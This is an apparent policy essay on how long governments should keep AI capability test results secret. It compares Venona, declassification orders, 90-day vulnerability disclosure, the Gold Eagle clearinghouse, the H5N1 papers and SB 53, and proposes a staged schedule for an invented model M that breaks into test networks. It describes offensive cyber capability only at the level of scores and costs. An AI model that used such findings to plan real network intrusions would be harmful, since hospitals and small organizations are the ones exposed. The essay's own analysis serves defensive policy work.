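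Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. If M can break into a company today, later models almost certainly can too, so the finding stays true but understates the danger. If M fails, a later model may succeed within months. A government that publishes a reassuring result a year late could therefore do more harm than one that never publishes it.

#### How soon other models catch up

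Classifying M's score also hides very little from a capable attacker once other models have the same abilities. If Chinese models are about ninety days behind American ones, as some estimates suggest, then on METR's trend they can complete tasks a little over half as long as American models can. Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so an attacker can remove their safeguards and repeat a test like the one M took.

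The ninety-day figure is rough, and the gap in cyberattack ability may be larger or smaller than the gap in general ability. But even a one-year gap would be far shorter than the forty-odd years that NSA and its predecessors kept the first translations from the public.

### When a short delay protects people

A delay can be useful even when rediscovery rates are high. At r = 50 per cent, 84 per cent of secrets are still exclusive after three months, and defenders can do a lot in that time if they have something to repair.

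Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, and the maker needs thirty days to repair it. In RAND's data, developers took a median of twenty-two days to turn a flaw into working attack code. If the maker announces the flaw at once, a typical attacker will be ready eight days before the repair. If the maker keeps quiet, the hospitals are in danger only if someone else has already found the flaw or finds it within those thirty days. At r = 50 per cent a year, the chance of a new discovery in that time is between 5 and 6 per cent, so silence is the better choice.

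Now suppose other people find half of such flaws every week. The chance of rediscovery within thirty days is then about 95 per cent, and silence mainly prevents hospitals from disconnecting the software while they wait. Torvalds's proposal makes sense in this second case, because secrecy hinders the people doing the repairs and barely slows anyone else. AI also strengthens the case for silence in one respect, because attackers who hear of a flaw may now need much less than twenty-two days.

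The argument for a short delay is stronger for harmful output, such as M's attack code, than for the conclusion that M can break into a company. No single repair will prevent such break-ins, and most defenders can't start hiring night staff or separating their networks until they hear the news. Officials might reasonably take a few weeks to warn power companies and hospitals privately. A longer delay mostly leaves other people less time to prepare.

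### Who is exposed

The spying described in the Venona telegrams had been over for decades by 1980, but a model that can attack networks is a present danger, and many of the people at risk have never used it.

| | Venona translations after 1980 | Results for an AI model in use |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Wartime espionage, long finished | Attacks that someone could attempt today |
| Who suffers from not knowing | Historians, accused people and their families | Organizations with weak networks and people who rely on them |
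| What they could do with the finding | Correct the record or answer an accusation | Repair, monitor or disconnect their systems |
| Value of publishing years late | High, except to those who have died | Low for anyone already attacked |

*Users.* Someone who asks M for help with letters would learn little of personal use from its hacking score. A business that lets M operate its computers has more reason to care. It could limit what M can access, or keep a second supplier in case officials withdraw the model, as they did with two others in June. The finding would also matter to a hospital's patients, whose records may be at risk whether or not the hospital uses AI.

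*Network defenders* have the most to gain, and they need the score as well as the conclusion, because the cost of an attack determines who is worth attacking. A criminal who expects to extort $5,000 from a dental practice would not pay a skilled hacker for two weeks' work, but might pay the $168 that a typical successful run cost in the British institute's December test. That result shows small organizations that being too poor to interest an expert may no longer protect them, although it does not show that a model could break into a dental practice at that price, since the test network had its own peculiarities.

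Members of Congress have to decide whether testing should remain voluntary and how much to spend on defence. Officials can brief them in secret, but members cannot use that evidence to persuade voters or ask an independent specialist whether the test was sound. To judge whether the scheme works, they would need to see the decisions and the general rule behind them, but not the test material.

*Rival companies.* A rival that learned of M's abilities could check its own models for the same danger, and could also decide to catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how seriously developers take the possibility of rivals catching up. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that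 could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to withhold a training method but a poor one to withhold a score like M's, from which a rival would learn that something is possible but not how to do it.

NSA may already share its assessments with developers, so secrecy may leave rivals knowing more about the findings than hospitals do. The secrecy around Venona likewise left Moscow knowing more about the project than most of the CIA did, though the Army never intended that.

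### Acting on evidence the public cannot see

The government acted on secret evidence in both cases, but secrecy constrained it much more with Venona. Prosecutors could not show the telegrams to a jury, so they had to find other evidence or let a suspect go, as they apparently did with Theodore Hall. The officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June needed no jury, and their directive took effect within hours. They therefore had less reason to consider releasing some of the evidence.

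The AI case is milder in other ways. Anthropic knew broadly what worried the government and could dispute it, whereas the Rosenbergs' lawyers never learned that the telegrams existed. Officials also lifted the controls within three weeks, but the Rosenbergs' executions were irreversible.

Secrecy can also hide a failure to act. Suppose NSA's tests showed that a model could take over well-defended networks, and officials allowed it to be sold to the public anyway. They might have had good reasons, but outsiders would not know to ask for them. Anti-Communists who suspected a similar failure in the 1950s were partly right but could not prove it.

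### Arguing without the test results

Missing evidence distorted the argument about Soviet espionage, and it could also distort the argument about AI. People who warn about AI and people who call the warnings hype are now arguing without seeing the US government's results, and either side can claim that those results would support it.

The reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic is a small example. Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company, and that it set off fears that AI would rapidly improve itself without human help. METR had warned that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that its own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers had the alarming conclusion but little of the evidence that might have tempered or confirmed it. To its credit,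 METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what was missing.

The British institute, the developers' own reports and independent testers give the public far more information than Americans had in 1950. This lets people check results such as METR's time horizons. Fithian recalculated them with a different statistical method, ErnestScribbler checked the effect of unreliable human timings, and Naam compared the projections with other companies' figures. They disagree about the evidence, but they can all examine it, which they can't do with NSA's benchmarks.

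Ignorance is therefore unlikely to distort the AI debate as badly as it distorted the argument about Communist spies. It could still mislead people about the government itself, as it did with DES. When IBM and NSA would not explain the cipher's design, many people suspected that NSA had hidden a weakness in it. In 1994, seventeen years after the government adopted the cipher, Coppersmith wrote that the designers had instead been hiding the reason for one of its strengths.

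## Rules that would end a delay

NSA's Venona papers had no release date, so the translations stayed secret until two researchers appealed and a new CIA director took an interest. Several rules now set such a date, or at least make someone responsible for choosing one. The table compares the rules that could apply to an AI finding.

| Rule | Who decides | When the clock starts | What extends it | How it fails |
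|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic declassification of US records | The agency concerned, subject to an appeals panel and the president | When an official creates the record | Nine exemptions, usually for up to 50 years | Agencies exempt whole groups of files or miss the deadline |
| Ten-year limit proposed by Moynihan's commission | The agency concerned | When an official classifies the information | A new certificate from the agency | Congress never enacted it |
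| 90-day disclosure of software flaws | Usually whoever found the flaw | When the finder tells the software's maker | Agreement between finder and maker | Attackers find the flaw first, or the maker never answers |
| US review of flaws that agencies find | A board of several agencies | When an agency submits the flaw | A yearly decision to keep it secret | The flaw leaks |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | The Treasury and other agencies | The order sets no clock | Nothing to extend | Makers need not repair the flaw |
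| Early access for trusted partners | The government and the developer | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | The order does not provide for it | No date for telling anyone else |

### Automatic declassification

President Clinton signed Executive Order 12958 on 17 April 1995. The order it replaced had no mechanism for automatic declassification, as the Department of Justice noted that year. Section 3.4 of the new order (govinfo, 1995) gave agencies five years to prepare. After that, any classified record of permanent historical value would be declassified automatically once it was more than 25 years old, even if nobody had reviewed it.

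Agencies could still withhold nine kinds of information, including any that would "impair U.S. cryptologic systems or activities", reveal how an intelligence method worked, seriously harm relations with a foreign government, or break an international agreement. Most of NSA's reasons for withholding Venona could have fit these exemptions.

The deadline did not hold. According to *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013), agencies had an estimated 1.5 billion pages to review, and many took years to start. Clinton postponed the deadline from April 2000 to October 2001, or to April 2003 for records that involved several agencies or intelligence methods. President Bush then postponed it to the end of 2006. In 1998 the White House let ten agencies, including NSA, exempt whole series of files. The CIA's exemption covered 94.5 million pages, about 60 per cent of the records it would otherwise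 have had to review.

President Obama replaced the order with *Executive Order 13526* (2009), whose text the Information Security Oversight Office publishes. It still governed classification in August 2026, according to the office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*. The order keeps the 25-year rule and the cryptologic exemption, but it forbids indefinite classification, including for papers marked "originating agency's determination required", as NSA's Venona memos of 1996 were. Most exempted information must be declassified after 50 years. An interagency panel can reject an agency's claim to an exemption, though the head of the agency can appeal to the president. The order also ended the intelligence agencies' power to veto the panel's decisions, a change the Federation of American Scientists welcomed.

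The way agencies review records also limits what the public gets. David found that every agency except the CIA worked on a "pass-fail" basis, withholding a whole document if one word still needed protection. NSA declassified more than its reputation suggests, releasing 38 million of the 48 million pages it reviewed between 1995 and 2006, or 79 per cent. The CIA declassified 22 per cent of its pages between 1995 and 2011. David doubts that the government's totals are accurate, however. NSA can also keep its records for fifty years before it has to transfer them to the National Archives.

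In September 2026, Lauren Harper called the system broken in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The same month, almost 25 years after the 9/11 attacks, the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, was still asking for two sets of records that the 9/11 Commission had compiled, according to its report *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026).

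### Would the 25-year rule have released Venona sooner?

The 1995 order did not bring the release forward. NSA published its first forty-nine translations eighty-five days after Clinton signed it, nearly five years before the original deadline. If the agency had waited until the rule required release, it could have kept the translations secret until the end of 2006 without claiming an exemption.

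A 25-year rule probably would not have done much more even if it had existed from the start. The rule counts from the date of the translation, not the date of the telegram. A translation that Meredith Gardner issued in 1948 would have been due for release at the end of 1973. Analysts were still working on Venona then, and NSA would surely have claimed the cryptologic exemption. The telegram about ZVENO, which analysts finished translating in 1979, would not have been due until the end of 2004.

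Under the current order, an agency can also treat related files as one block and count the deadline from the newest record. If NSA had treated Venona as a block that closed in 1980, the deadline would have been 31 December 2005, more than ten years after the actual release. Pass-fail review could have kept more text secret, because a single codeword that still needed deleting would have kept the whole page secret. NSA was still deleting the codeword UMBRA from translations in early 1996.

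The rule would have helped in one way, by requiring NSA to claim its exemptions in writing and letting an outside panel ask whether they still made sense after the Soviet Union broke up. That might have led to a release a few years before 1995.

#### The same clock applied to an AI test

An official who classifies an AI test result in 2026 and cannot settle on an earlier declassification date must normally choose 2036, and may choose a date as late as 2051. Release on either date would be too late to help anyone defending a network, because AI results go out of date within months.

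The order requires officials to look first for an earlier date or event. Without any new law, an official could choose the day the developer puts the model on general sale or the day an open-weight model reaches the same score.

A test record may also never reach its 25-year date. Automatic declassification covers only records that archivists judge to be permanently valuable, and David puts these at about 8 per cent of all classified records. If archivists judge a test log to be temporary, the agency may eventually destroy it without publishing it.

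The order also lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it under FOIA, but only if the head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official takes part in or directs the decision. If officials classified the government's unpublished testing framework after Protect Democracy's request in August, the markings on the document should identify who was responsible.

### What Moynihan's commission proposed

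Senator Moynihan's commission wanted Congress to set the rules, because a president can rewrite an executive order at any time. Its March 1997 report proposed that information stay classified for no more than ten years unless the agency certified, after looking at current risks, that it still needed protection. After thirty years the government would have to release it unless release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing activity.

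Moynihan and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican who had served on the commission, introduced a bill based on these ideas in 1997. A Senate committee approved a version the next year, but Congress never passed it. The government did adopt some of the commission's smaller recommendations. Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in 2000, and Obama's order set up a national declassification centre. NSA, which lent the commission a classification adviser for eighteen months, says the commission significantly influenced later policy.

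The ten-year limit would have suited Venona better than the 25-year rule. Analysts finished the last translations in 1980, so the limit on those would have expired in 1990, and NSA would then have had to explain why publishing them was still dangerous. The agency could have issued itself a certificate, so the limit might not have brought publication forward at all, and could hardly have done so by more than five years. But NSA would have had to reconsider the question as the Soviet Union weakened, even if no historian had asked.

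### Disclosing software flaws in stages

Software security researchers have a much faster system. CERT/CC is a centre that helps them work with software makers. Its guide, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes the process as collecting reports of flaws, sharing them with those concerned, and then disclosing the flaws and their remedies more widely. The researcher tells the maker first, so that a repair is ready before most attackers learn of the flaw.

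Ninety days is the best-known deadline, largely because of Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. The team tells the maker about a flaw and publishes the details ninety days later, even if the maker has done nothing. If the maker issues a fix in time, the team normally waits another thirty days so users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

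The deadline works because the finder controls it and has no reason to protect the maker from embarrassment. Under the declassification rules, however, the agency that wants to keep a secret is usually the first to decide whether to release it.

In 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice within a week of reporting a flaw. The notice gives the maker, the product and the date when the ninety days will end, but no technical details. The public therefore knows that a flaw exists and when to expect the details. NSA could have issued a similar notice about the Venona translations in 1987, once *Spycatcher* had described the programme.

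In July 2026 NSA endorsed staged disclosure in guidance for software makers. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, advises makers to set time frames for repair and disclosure in advance but does not recommend a number of days. Under the guidance, makers and finders may agree to extend the time for development and testing, but should avoid undue delay.

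Under the guidance, delays should be kept short because attackers may find the flaw independently and because a secret is more likely to leak when many people share it. The agencies also warn makers against repairing a flaw without announcing it, because customers are then less likely to install the repair. This advice does not bind NSA when it finds a flaw itself.

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists ways the process goes wrong. Some vendors cannot be reached or refuse to cooperate, and attackers sometimes start using a flaw before it is made public.

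#### When the government finds the flaw

US agencies that find a new software flaw follow a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a November 2017 White House charter, a board of several agencies weighs the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations against the danger to people who use the software. If the board votes to tell the maker, the government should normally do so within days. If it votes for secrecy, it must reconsider the decision every year.

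The yearly review is stricter than anything NSA faced over Venona, but it sets no final date, so the board can keep renewing the secrecy. Agencies can also leave some flaws out of the review if they learned of them under agreements with foreign governments or private companies.

A case from just before the charter shows how such secrecy can fail. The NSA had reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when someone stole the tool it used to do so. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in many countries, including some in British hospitals. Many victims had not installed the fix. An earlier warning to Microsoft would not have saved all of them, but it would have given them years to install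 the fix instead of two months.

### Telling a few parties first

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which the NSA tests AI models, created two ways to warn some people before others. One handles software flaws, and the other gives selected organizations early use of a powerful model.

Section 2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to work with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle (White House, 2026). Officials told reporters they would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

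Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw in a report is real and whether someone else has already reported it. A report that meets the requirements then opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The maker can then learn of the flaw and prepare a repair. The White House also promises to send defenders in government and industry a ranked list of what to fix.

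Gold Eagle is a sensible form of staged disclosure for individual flaws, but it has no deadline and no power to enforce one. It coordinates repairs but does not order them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect the sensitive reports it collected. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organizations decide what to repair first.

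Companies may also hesitate to take part. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, advised them to check whether existing legal protections for sharing information about cyber threats would cover what they sent to Gold Eagle. Another worry is that the order does not address whether NSA may use a flaw for spying while the maker is still repairing it.

Gold Eagle also does not deal with capability findings. In the invented case of model M, it could tell the maker of the file-server software about the flaw that M exploited, but it has no duty to tell a hospital that M broke into a company's network in seven of twenty attempts. M could still look for another flaw after the maker had repaired this one.

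The order also allows trusted partners early access to covered models, which comes closer to sharing such a finding. The government can have a model for up to thirty days before the partners do, down from ninety in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The partners can then use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and so learn roughly what it can do.

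The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A rural hospital would still need someone who knew how to use such a model safely.

Everyone else might not hear that a covered model exists. The order does not require the government to name the partners, describe what they found or set a date for telling the public. A large bank among the partners could therefore spend months fixing its network while a smaller rival doesn't know there is anything to fix.

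### Publishing part of a result

A government that cannot safely publish everything can still publish some parts. A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 shows why this can be hard.

Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

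In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Public health officials and scientists with a good reason to see them would receive the details privately. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 instead favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

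The board met again in March to consider the revised papers. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full, and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his data and methods. *Nature* printed Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* printed Fouchier's in June.

By then, the revised papers explained the risks more clearly and stated that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board had also heard that knowing the mutations could help health workers watch for dangerous strains. Officials had found no practical way to give the details only to approved people, partly because of export controls and the Freedom of Information Act.

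The last problem matters most for AI tests. The board's first plan depended on a private channel that did not exist, so the board had to choose between publishing the methods and withholding them from people who could use them to protect others. Gold Eagle provides such a channel for software flaws, but nobody has built one for a finding that a model can help design a pathogen.

Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, but few people could have done so, so the outcome does not prove that the majority was right in March. The six who opposed Fouchier's publication could also point out that a journal can print a withheld method later but can never take back a published one. That is a good argument for caution about harmful output, but it has little force against publishing conclusions, which the board had been willing to do from the beginning.

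#### California's rule on redactions

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

A developer that removes information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full text for five years. An official or a court may then be able to compare the two versions and see whether the explanation was honest.

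The law requires a developer to keep the text for at least five years, but the developer can comply without ever publishing the missing passages. Because the law applies to companies, it cannot make NSA or CAISI explain what they leave out.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. SB 53's redaction rules therefore stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. A developer should check whether either has happened before relying on the rules.

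### A schedule for one invented evaluation

The illustrative schedule below combines parts of these rules and applies them to M. No government has adopted it. The laboratory finishes its twenty attempts on 1 March 2027, and the maker of the file-server software needs twenty-five days to repair the flaw.

| When | What the laboratory tells | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 1 March 2027 | The flaw and the attack code | The software's maker |
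| | All the results, but not the test material | M's developer |
| | The conclusion, with advice on protection | Hospitals, power companies and other exposed organizations |
| | That it has tested a model for attacks on networks and will report by 30 May | The public |
| After the repair, 26 March 2027 | The product's name, the repair and the conclusion | The public |
| Day 90, 30 May 2027 | The score, the cost, the test conditions, a general version of the threshold, and the decision to limit M to vetted customers | The public |
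| M's retirement, here 1 March 2029 | The replica network and M's commands, with a reason for each deletion | The public |

Deadlines are counted from the end of the last attempt. If they were counted from the day the laboratory approved its report, officials could postpone them all by leaving the report in draft.

The first public notice names the kind of danger but not the model or the product. A vaguer notice might alarm people the finding does not affect, as the December warning about cryptography may have alarmed Bitcoin owners.

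If the maker has no repair by day 90, the laboratory still publishes the conclusion and the score. It also names the product and explains how to disconnect or shield it, but withholds the attack code. Someone outside both the laboratory and the developer could allow one thirty-day extension, to 29 June, and would have to publish the reason. If M has not gone on sale by then, the laboratory can leave out M's name.

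M's retirement is a poor trigger for release on its own. The laboratory may still be using the replica network to test M's successors, and publishing it would spoil those tests. If M were an open-weight model, it would never really retire, because people could keep running copies. A better rule would require the laboratory to release the test material when it stops using it, or within three years at the latest, by 1 March 2030. Until then, an outside inspector could hold a complete copy so that nobody could quietly alter or destroy the record.

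A biology test would need a different last row. The laboratory could still publish the conclusion, the score and the decision, but it would keep a recipe for a pathogen secret for as long as the recipe remained dangerous.

### Objections from both sides

People who want longer secrecy can object that a ninety-day delay suits software flaws because the maker can fix them. Nobody can fix M's general skill at breaking into networks that way, and a hospital may need years to replace its old equipment, so most of the danger would remain on day 90.

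That is true, but waiting longer would not remove it either, and the hospital cannot ask for money to replace the equipment until it knows why the equipment needs replacing. The objection is stronger when the weakness is in cryptography that has no good substitute. In such a case, a schedule should let officials delay only the part that would help an attacker.

They could also argue that individually harmless reports may be harmful when combined. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. Scores from ten models might show which attacks NSA tests for and which it has overlooked. Publishing only one overall score for each model would remove most of this risk.

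A fixed deadline could also make developers more reluctant to submit their models. Some might wait until a model was almost ready for sale, leaving the government less time to act. The British institute publishes results and still has access to leading models, but it cannot block a release.

Those who want immediate publication object to the early stages because every private warning gives some people a head start, and whoever chooses the recipients will tend to choose organizations they already know. The warning may also leak, as CISA and NSA acknowledge, and then attackers will know about the danger while most defenders do not. Linus Torvalds had similar doubts about secrecy when he proposed treating flaws found with AI as public from the start.

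This argument is much more persuasive for the conclusion than for the attack code, where it goes too far as long as a repair is likely within weeks and few other people have found the flaw. In the schedule above, the public waits twenty-five days to learn that M can break into a defended network, and the only benefit is that hospitals and power companies hear first. If the laboratory cannot reach most of them quickly, it should publish the conclusion on day 0 and hold back only the product's name and the attack code.
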